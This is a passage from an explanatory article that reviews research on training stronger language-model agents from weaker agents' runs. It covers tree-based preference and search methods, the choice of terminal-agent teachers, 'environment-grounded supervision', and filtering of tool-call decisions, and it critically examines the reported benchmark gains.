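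The weak agent was Llama 2 7B and the student was Llama 2 13B. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B model on expert runs, then had it attempt each training task several times with varying randomness. The environment scored every run. The weak floor is the fine-tuned 7B model's test score. For the ceiling, they fine-tuned the 13B model on expert runs and then used preference optimization, pairing a preferred expert run with a rejected run from the model itself. This ceiling is more demanding than fine-tuning alone.

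The main comparison in the agent experiments doesn't include a student trained simply to imitate all the weak agent's runs, so it can't show how much of the later gains plain fine-tuning would have achieved. The mathematics experiments did measure the effect of plain fine-tuning.

### Two shopping runs that part at the third action

Suppose the request is for black running shoes in size 9 for under $60, and the weak agent makes three runs. The scores here are made up.

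| Run | First action | Second | Third | Fourth | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Search for black running shoes | Open shoe 1 | Choose size 9 | Buy | 1.0 |
| B | Search for black running shoes | Open shoe 1 | Buy | | 0.5 |
| C | Search for black running shoes | Open shoe 2 | Choose size 9 | Buy | 0.8 |

Runs A and B share their first two actions and differ at the third, where B buys the shoe in the default size. Ye and colleagues merge such runs into a tree. Two steps become one branch if they follow the same earlier steps, their actions are identical, and the pages the agent saw are similar enough. Even a small difference in wording creates a new branch.

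Their simpler method, Tree DPO, turns each point where runs part into a preference pair, with the better-scoring continuation as the preferred half. Yang and colleagues also built such pairs in mathematics, but their two solutions had no common beginning. Here the shared actions cancel out of the comparison that training tries to increase:

$$\log\frac{\pi(\text{A})}{\pi(\text{B})} = \log\frac{\pi(\text{choose size 9, buy}\mid\text{search, open shoe 1})}{\pi(\text{buy}\mid\text{search, open shoe 1})}$$

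Training on this pair makes the student more likely to choose a size before buying, without penalising the search, which was fine. Training on two unrelated runs would lower the probability of every step in the failed one, including the good ones. Song and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own method, which treats a failed run as wrong from its first action.

The second method searches the tree for one good run per task and fine-tunes the student on it. At each branch point, the search follows the branch with the highest value of

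$$\frac{r}{c} + \gamma\sqrt{\frac{\log C}{c}}$$

where *r* is the total reward it has collected through that branch, *c* is the number of times it has taken the branch, and *C* is the total number of visits. The first term favours branches that have done well, and the second favours those it has rarely tried, with γ setting the balance.

In the example, shoe 1 averages 0.75 over its two runs and shoe 2 scores 0.8, so a plain average would favour shoe 2. But the search keeps returning to the better continuation. After two visits to "choose size 9" and one to "buy", shoe 1's average is 2.5/3 = 0.83. With γ = 1, the values of the two continuations are 1.74 and 1.55, so the search chooses size 9 again. It ends up favouring shoe 1, and the student trains on run A.

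The tree merges the weak agent's runs only where they share the same opening actions, so every path from start to finish repeats the actions of one of those runs. The search therefore cannot join the opening of one run to the ending of another, although Ye and colleagues describe it as combining the best parts of the tree. If it continues long enough, it should settle on the best-scoring run. Fine-tuning on that run directly would be almost the same method without a tree or a search, but the main comparison doesn't include it.

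The scores in the tree also measure how well the weak agent did after an action, and the student might do differently. If shoe 3 fits the request exactly but comes in several widths, and the weak agent always forgets to choose one, the tree marks opening shoe 3 as a mistake. The student then learns to avoid the best product, even if it would have chosen the right width.

### Results on the three tasks

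The scores are average rewards on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model and training | WebShop | ScienceWorld | AlfWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agent (7B), expert runs | 47.1 | 41.2 | 44.8 |
| Student (13B), expert runs | 51.0 | 53.6 | 51.5 |
| Student, expert runs, then pairs from its own runs | 52.0 | 54.9 | 53.7 |
| Student, pairs from the weak agent's tree | 53.2 | 55.4 | 56.0 |
| Student, weak agent's runs chosen by search | 56.9 | 58.2 | 57.5 |
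| Ceiling | 58.3 | 56.9 | 59.0 |

The student that learned from the search outperformed the weak agent by 9.8 to 17 points in all three environments, and beat the 13B model that had learned from expert runs alone by 4.6 to 6 points. It passed the ceiling by 1.3 points on ScienceWorld and fell about 1.5 points short on the other two tasks.

The student almost certainly surpassed its untrained self, although the table has no score for the untrained 13B model. Song and colleagues' untrained Llama 2 7B scored 17.9 on WebShop, 3.1 on unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks and 0 on AlfWorld. The weak agent was therefore probably far better than the student was before training. It was weak in that it was smaller and did worse than the larger model after the same expert training.

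The team says its gains rely "entirely on weak models", but every judgement came from the environment's scores. Without them, the tree would record what the weak agent did but not which branch was better. The weak agent also first learned the task from expert runs. Its own contribution was a set of possible actions, and the experiment cannot show what a student would learn if the weak agent had to judge them too.

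The result again depends on the choice of ceiling. By the usual formula, the search recovered 88% of the performance gap on WebShop, but the figure would be 251% if the ceiling were the student fine-tuned on expert runs, as in many earlier experiments. The paper's text reports a much lower recovery under weak supervision, up to 39.4%. That number fits a ScienceWorld score of 54.9 if the gap starts at the expert-trained student (1.3 out of 3.3 points), so it measures something different from the 88%.

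The ceiling also looks low. In Song and colleagues' experiments, plain fine-tuning on expert runs brought Llama 2 7B to 63.1 on WebShop and the 13B model to 66.3. Ye and colleagues used the same evaluation set-up and number of WebShop test tasks, but their expert-trained models scored about 15 points lower, and their best student scored below Song and colleagues' 7B model. On unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks, Song and colleagues' 13B model reached 68.6 with a method very similar to the one that produced the 56.9 ceiling. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned only a small set of added parameters, which may explain part of the difference. The student might well have trailed a better-trained ceiling in every comparison.

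Some of the margins are also small. The AlfWorld scores correspond to 77 of 134 tasks for the search student, 69 for the expert-trained one and 79 for the ceiling, and the difference between two of these scores has a standard error of about six points. On ScienceWorld, the search student scored 57.6 with trees built from five runs per task, 58.2 with six and 54.9 with seven. The table above uses the six-run score, and with seven runs the student no longer beats the ceiling.

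The gain over expert training is more convincing because it also appeared with two other students. The search raised Llama 3 8B 4.5 to 8.4 points above its expert-trained score and Llama 2 70B 4.5 to 5.3 points above its own. Llama 3 8B's weak agent was Llama 2 13B, a larger model that scored lower after expert training. All these experiments used the same three environments, so they are not fully independent, but a gain in all nine comparisons is unlikely to be luck.

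Ye and colleagues also report success rates, but their "success" must include purchases that only partly fit the request. The weak agent's success rate on WebShop is 87%, although its average reward is only 47.1. An agent that earned full marks on 87% of the tasks would average at least 87. When *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (2025) retested Song and colleagues' method on WebShop, the success rate was 42.0% and the average reward 0.68. The success rate was lower than the average reward, as expected if success means full marks.

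### What the failures add

Ye and colleagues' main results do not separate the contribution of failures from that of successes. In the method that worked best, the student trained on a failed run only when it was the best one available. Otherwise, failures only helped the search choose which runs to use. Tree DPO, which uses failures as the rejected half of each preference pair, had a smaller gain over expert training, of 1.8 to 4.5 points.

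Song and colleagues' experiments isolate the effect better, although the failures came from the student itself. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on expert runs and had it attempt the training tasks. They then either added its successful runs to the training data or paired its worse runs with expert ones for preference optimization.

| Training | WebShop | ScienceWorld, unfamiliar tasks | AlfWorld, unfamiliar tasks |
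|---|---|---|---|
| Expert runs | 63.1 | 53.0 | 67.2 |
| Expert runs and the model's own successes | 63.6 | 54.3 | 66.4 |
| Expert runs, then pairs with the model's own failures | 67.4 | 65.0 | 72.4 |

Training on the failures added 4 to 12 points, while training on more successes added almost nothing. The agent could already produce those successes, so it had little to learn from them. Its failures showed where it went wrong, and the paired expert runs showed a better approach. Similarly, according to the survey, keeping a failed decision with its correction can teach an agent to recognise and repair mistakes.

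A student apparently needs to know roughly how to do a task before it can learn from comparisons between good and bad runs. Song and colleagues also trained a model on WebShop without expert runs, using only the environment's scores to compare the untrained model's attempts. Preference optimization on these pairs lowered the model's score from 17.9 to 12.5. Fine-tuning it on its successful runs instead raised the score to 48.4, and preference optimization on the pairs then raised it to 51.2.

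Song and colleagues also found a reason for caution about Tree DPO, which tries to locate the decisive action. They built pairs that differed in a single step and judged each step by how the run ended. With the same training settings as before, the WebShop score fell from 63.1 to 8.3. Gentler settings brought it back to 62.8, still no better than expert training alone. They suspect that the final score is a poor measure of one action's quality. Tree DPO's pairs should be less noisy, because a tree averages over several runs and compares everything that follows the branch point. However, in their main comparison, Ye and colleagues do not test these pairs against ordinary pairs from the same weak runs.

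*Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) proposes using a weaker agent, such as an earlier copy of the strong agent, purely as a contrast. The strong agent trains on its differences from the weaker one, while a known target answer guides the training. This resembles LightReasoner, which pushed a student away from a small model's preferences but used no known answers.

### What the guarantee assumes

Ye and colleagues offer a theorem to explain how a student can outperform one that learned from expert runs. It covers Tree DPO but not the search, which worked better. If *R* is a policy's average score, the theorem states

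$$R(\hat\pi) = R(\pi_{\text{expert}}) + \big(R(\pi^*) - R(\pi_{\text{expert}})\big) - C\sqrt{\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{weak}}) + \log(N/\delta)}{N}}$$

where π̂ is the trained student, π_expert the same model after fine-tuning on expert runs, π_weak the weak agent, *N* the number of preference pairs and δ a small probability of failure. The expert-trained score cancels, so the formula reduces to the score of an ideal policy π\* minus an error that shrinks as the number of pairs grows. If π_expert scores 51 and π\* scores 60, the student wins as long as the error is below 9. Nobody can check this for a real model, because *C* and π\* are unknown.

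The theorem assumes that π\* exists, is better than the expert-trained student, and prefers the better-scoring run in every pair. This last condition fails in the example with shoe 3, where the ideal policy would open the shoe that the weak agent's runs mark as a mistake. The proof also assumes that a student that fits the pairs better will score higher on the task. So the theorem assumes most of what it should explain.

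The derivation also has a gap. Training penalises the student for moving away from the weak agent, and the proof treats this penalty as a fixed loss that depends on the distance between π\* and π_weak. In the final formula, that distance appears only inside the term that shrinks with more pairs. But more pairs would not remove the loss unless the developer also relaxes the penalty. This matters in practice because a strong student's ideal policy may be very different from its weak teacher's.

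### Learning from ranked demonstrations

Methods for surpassing a poor demonstrator by comparing its attempts predate language-model agents. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which trains a neural network to give higher total reward to better-ranked runs, then uses that reward to train an agent by reinforcement learning. The network has to learn what distinguishes better runs from worse ones, and the agent can take this further than any demonstration did. Given 12 demonstrations per game from an agent still in training, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games, scoring 221 against 32 in Breakout. These results are the best of three training runs, and the agent failed badly when the learned reward was wrong. It scored nothing on Hero, and on Pong the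 reward favoured long games over winning ones. In a simulated robot task, T-REX tolerated about 15% of pairs being ranked in the wrong order. It also worked on most of the robot tasks when runs were ranked only by when the demonstrator had produced them during its own training. Direct-OPD uses the same kind of evidence, taking a small model's change during training as a sign of what earned reward.

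### Software repair with a lower-scoring teacher

In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the weak agent probably started out ahead of the untrained student. In *SWE-growth*, a study of software repair, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a teacher that initially scored slightly lower than its student. Before training, the student, Qwen3-Coder-30B, solved 199 of the 731 repair tasks in SWE-bench Pro, and the teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, solved 192. The teacher has fewer parameters in total, but it does more computation per token because the student uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token.

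A third model creates the training tasks by inserting bugs into working code, and the team keeps only bugs that make a test fail. The student and teacher each attempt every repair four times, and the tests determine which attempts succeed. If the student fails all four times and the teacher succeeds at least twice, the team fine-tunes the student on the teacher's successful runs. After the student tries again, reinforcement learning uses the tasks on which it now sometimes succeeds, but less often than the teacher. The fine-tuning comes first because of a problem Park and colleagues had with logic puzzles, where one student almost never succeeded.

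A teacher that is worse overall can still help in this way if it solves some tasks that the student doesn't. This fits the finding of *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) that a teacher's benchmark score does not reflect the quality of its runs as training material. On the 688 tasks that all three models completed, the trained student solved 208, the untrained student 195, and the teacher 192.

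The student thus outperformed both its teacher and its earlier self, but by a small margin. It gained 13 tasks, or 1.9 percentage points, while repeated tests of the untrained model on the full benchmark had a standard deviation of 1.3 points. Liang and colleagues emphasise that the student solved 25 tasks that neither original model had solved. Some of these are probably ordinary variation between runs, because in the same experiment with a stronger teacher, the student gained 65 tasks and lost 44. The paper's main results also come from that stronger teacher, which solved 38.5% of the benchmark. Every demonstration passed the tests, and the method discards the weak teacher's failed repairs.

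## Why the best-scoring agent is not always the best teacher

In SWE-growth, a demonstration only had to pass the tests to become training material. Developers often assume that demonstrations should come from the strongest agent they can afford. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* tested that assumption on agents that type commands into a computer's terminal and read the output.

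The team, from the University of Hong Kong, Huawei and Nanyang Technological University, turned questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow into about 15,400 small tasks with automatic tests. Four agents attempted the tasks. For each agent, the team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on about 8,100 of its successful runs. These runs came only from tasks that all four agents had solved, so the students of different teachers trained on the same tasks. The team tested the students on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a separate set of 89 tasks, with three attempts at each.

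| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Average turns per run | 8B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 3.8 | 5.6% | 15.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 5.4 | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 6.7 | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 7.3 | 10.5% | 20.6% |
| None (student before training) | | | 2.5% | 3.4% |

Claude was by far the best agent but produced the worst students, while DeepSeek was the worst agent and produced the best ones. Weaker agents did not always teach better, though. GLM-5 beat Qwen3.5-Plus as an agent and also taught the 32B student better. Yuan and colleagues had found a similar mismatch in mathematics, where a small model trained with reinforcement learning taught better than a much larger model without it.

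The best and worst teachers are about five points apart for both students, or four to five tasks out of 89. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (*OpenThoughts-Agent*, 2026) tested other 8B students on the same benchmark, also with three attempts per task, and report standard errors of about 1 to 1.4 points. The gap between Claude and DeepSeek is therefore probably real, but most gaps between teachers ranked next to each other could be due to chance.

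The design also leaves out one advantage of a strong teacher, its ability to solve tasks the others can't. This probably put Claude at little disadvantage, because it solved 88.7% of the training tasks and DeepSeek about 84%. Claude had also written the tasks, their reference solutions and their tests, which may be one reason it solved them in so few turns.

Raoof and colleagues also found that the strongest model on benchmarks isn't necessarily the best teacher, but the choice of tasks mattered more in their experiments. Across 95 task sources, the 8B student's Terminal-Bench score ranged from 0.4% to 10.9%.

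### Explanations that the team ruled out

DeepSeek's runs were the longest, so they might have taught the students more about recovering from mistakes. To test this, the team had DeepSeek attempt 1,100 hard tasks five times each, then trained students on either the shortest or the longest successful run for each task.

| | Shortest successful runs | Longest successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average turns | 8.9 | 12.2 |
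| Turns with errors | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| 8B student | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| 32B student | 13.9% | 12.7% |

Training on the longer runs gave slightly worse results, by about one task out of 89. The test therefore gives no evidence that extra turns and errors help, and it is too weak to show that they do harm. Raoof and colleagues found that keeping runs with more turns improved their training data. Their filter may have worked partly by favouring harder tasks, an effect that comparing runs on the same task rules out.

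The team also removed every run in which the terminal displayed an error message, which left 1,700 tasks per teacher. DeepSeek's students still scored highest, at 7.9% for the 8B model and 19.1% for the 32B model, compared with 3.7% and 10.5% for Claude's. The 32B student lost 1.5 points with DeepSeek's smaller set and 4.1 to 6 points with the other teachers' sets. The team reads this as a sign of DeepSeek's consistency, but the 8B student lost about as much with DeepSeek (2.6 points) as with the others (1.9 to 3 points).

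Ease of imitation doesn't explain the result either. DeepSeek's runs were by far the hardest for the 32B student to predict, with a loss of 0.183 at the end of training, compared with 0.063 to 0.070 for the other three teachers' runs. By contrast, students in the mathematics experiments had seemed to learn more from text that resembled their own. The team suggests that DeepSeek's runs were hard to predict because they contained habits the student lacked.

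### Environment-grounded supervision

The team uses the term "environment-grounded supervision" for training material that shows an agent inspecting the relevant files, acting on what they contain, and checking the result. The following made-up runs show the difference between working with and without this habit. The task is to repair a script, report.py, that should add up the sales listed in sales.csv.

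| Turn | Grounded run | Ungrounded run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Print report.py | Overwrite report.py with a new script that adds up the column "amount" |
| 2 | Print the first lines of sales.csv, which has a column "amount" | Run report.py |
| 3 | Correct the column name in report.py | Declare the task finished |
| 4 | Run report.py | |
| 5 | Print the output and check the total | |

Both runs pass the tests, the second because its agent guessed the column name correctly. A student that imitates the second run learns to write column names it has never seen, and its code fails when a file uses a different name. Imitating the first run gives it a procedure that also works on the next file.

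To measure grounding, the team calculates a targeted observation ratio:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{actions that follow an inspection of a related file or folder}}{\text{all actions}}$$

The grounded run has two actions, editing the script and running it, and both follow an inspection of report.py, so its ratio is 100%. The ungrounded run also has two actions but no inspections, so its ratio is 0%. Real runs had much lower ratios than the grounded example, at 2.5% for Claude, 6.5% for Qwen3.5-Plus, 7.3% for GLM-5 and 13.4% for DeepSeek. The scores of the 32B students follow the same order.

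The ratio covers only part of the team's definition because it counts an inspection only if an action follows. The final check in the grounded run therefore does not raise the ratio. Yet when DeepSeek combined inspection and action in one turn, it inspected only after acting in 48% of cases and only before acting in 30%.

The four teachers differ in many ways, so a matching order is weak evidence. The team therefore varied the amount of grounding more directly. In one experiment, students read DeepSeek's complete runs, including what each inspection found, but were not trained to predict the turns that contained only inspections. The 8B student's score fell from 10.5% to 3.8%, and the 32B student's fell from 20.6% to 13.8%.

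This change also removed about 40% of the turns that the students were trained to produce, so some of the loss may come from having less training data. In a fairer comparison, the team excluded the same number of turns in each of three ways. The 32B student scored 19.7% without some of the inspections unrelated to later actions, 19.1% without randomly chosen inspections, and 17.2% without some of the inspections that supported later actions. The order of these scores fits the explanation, but the highest and lowest differ by about two tasks.

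The team also selected high-ratio and low-ratio runs from DeepSeek's attempts at the same hard tasks. The 32B student scored 14.6% with the high-ratio runs and 11.8% with the low-ratio runs, and the 8B student scored 7.5% and 5.6%, respectively.

In the most useful experiment, the team instructed Claude to inspect the files thoroughly and to modify them only after checking their contents. Claude's ratio rose from 2.5% to 6.6%, and the 32B student trained on its new runs scored 19.5% instead of 15.4%. This is about one task short of DeepSeek's student, so most of Claude's disadvantage as a teacher came from how it worked without this instruction. Claude itself also solved more of the training tasks, 95.4% instead of 88.7%. The instruction may have changed other things about its runs, such as their length. The team doesn't report how the untrained students perform with the same instruction,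 and that baseline would matter, given how much four examples in a prompt achieved in mathematics.

After training on 2,500 runs in which DeepSeek had not solved the task, the 32B student scored 16.1%, about the same as after training on 8,100 of Claude's successful runs. The 8B student scored 3.5%, barely above its 2.5% before training. Wrong solutions had also been useful in mathematics, but here apparently only the larger student benefited from failed runs.

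### Copying decisions instead of whole runs

A successful run can also contain individual decisions that a student should not copy. Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Trajectory2Gym* for agents that call software tools, for example to change a customer's order. Their student reads the full run but learns to produce only the decisions that pass several checks.

The main risk is information that the teacher had and the student will not have. Suppose a teacher receives a hint with an order number and uses it to cancel the order. The call works and the run succeeds, but the number appears nowhere in the conversation that the student reads. If *C* is what the student can see, *Z* the hidden information and *A* the teacher's action, the student's average loss cannot fall below

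$$H(A \mid C) = H(A \mid C, Z) + I(A; Z \mid C)$$

where *H* measures the remaining uncertainty about the action and *I* is the part of it that the hidden information would resolve. If ten order numbers look equally plausible, the student can do no better than pick the right one a tenth of the time, and training on this example teaches it to invent order numbers.

Hu and colleagues therefore train the student on a decision only if it meets four conditions:

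- the whole run succeeded
- the run completed the required steps in the right order
- the tool carried out the call without an error
- any identifiers in the call had already appeared in the visible conversation

Ye and colleagues used trees to judge an action by the scores of the runs that contained it. Here the outcome is only one condition, and the others depend on what happened at and before that step.

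In one training run, a customer wants to cancel two orders and change a third. The agent looks up the customer's email address and gets the error "user not found". It asks for a name and postcode, finds the account and completes the request. The student learns to write 19 of the run's 20 decisions, all but the failed lookup. That lookup and its error message remain in the text the student reads, so it learns how to continue after such an error without learning to make the call that failed.

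The rule is somewhat crude. Looking up the address the customer supplied was a sensible first step, and the rule excludes it only because it failed. It also uses nothing from runs that fail as a whole, although DeepSeek's failed runs helped the 32B terminal agent. The fourth condition also cannot show that a decision was right. If a customer asks to exchange two items and then confirms only one, the identifiers of both are visible, so only the checks on the whole run can catch an unwanted exchange of the other.

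### Results across five model sizes

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned five Qwen3 models with this method. Tau1 and Tau2 are simulated customer-service tasks, and BFCL mostly tests whether a model calls the right function with the right inputs.

| Student | Tau1 | Tau2 | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.5% → 34.4% | 23.3% → 37.5% | 55.9% → 66.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 24.2% → 44.2% | 19.2% → 69.2% | 62.9% → 74.9% |
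| Qwen3-8B | 27.9% → 51.1% | 25.0% → 74.2% | 67.3% → 78.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 32.0% → 58.0% | 25.0% → 80.8% | 72.0% → 79.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 44.4% → 66.8% | 28.3% → 84.2% | 77.6% → 80.9% |

Every model improved on all three benchmarks, and its average score rose by 16.9 to 29.8 points. As a side effect, four of the five models got 6 to 13 points worse at a group of BFCL questions that call for a single immediate function call. Hu and colleagues suspect that these models had learned to gather information first even when they didn't need to.

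The gains come from the whole method, so they don't show how much the selection of decisions contributed. Hu and colleagues tested the parts separately on the 8B model:

| Part of the method | Gain in the average score |
|---|---|
| Creating new runs for rare kinds of interaction | 3.6 points |
| Training only on decisions that pass the checks | 2.8 points |
| Selecting runs for variety | 2.3 points |
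| Giving every run equal weight | 8.0 points |

The largest gain comes from correcting how much long runs count in training. A long run produces several training examples, so without the correction it counts several times as much as a short one. Selecting decisions added 2.8 points, compared with 27.9 for the whole method on this model, although the gains of the parts don't simply add up.

Hu and colleagues describe differences of a few points as directional, because they trained each version once and ran each test task once. One airline task in Tau2 moves the average by 0.56 points. They acknowledge that the Tau1 airline test uses the same 50 tasks from which they built training runs. On the Tau1 retail tasks, which they kept separate from training, the five models still gained 15 to 28 points.

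### Every measured teacher was stronger than its student

The terminal experiments were not weak-to-strong training, because every teacher was far stronger than the students. DeepSeek, the weakest teacher, scored 39.3% on Terminal-Bench, while the students scored 2.5% and 3.4% before training. The best student, a 32B model trained on 15,300 of DeepSeek's runs, reached 24.3%. Hu and colleagues don't name or score the model that collected their runs, so readers can't tell whether any of their students surpassed it.

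The evidence therefore shows that a benchmark score is a poor guide for choosing among stronger teachers, but not that a weak agent can improve a stronger one. A careful weak agent might still teach a strong one to look before it acts, since Claude evidently didn't do so enough by default. A direct test would train a strong agent on a weaker agent's runs and compare it with the same agent given two sentences of instruction instead, which were enough to improve Claude.

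Other comparisons also give reasons not to prefer weak teachers. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) found that 235B and 671B models often taught worse than the 32B reasoning model QwQ, but that a 4B reasoning model could also be ineffective as a teacher for a 14B student. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the highest-scoring teacher was the least effective. But students of weaker teachers learned quickly at first and then stopped improving early, especially on hard benchmarks, because those teachers were limited by their own ability.
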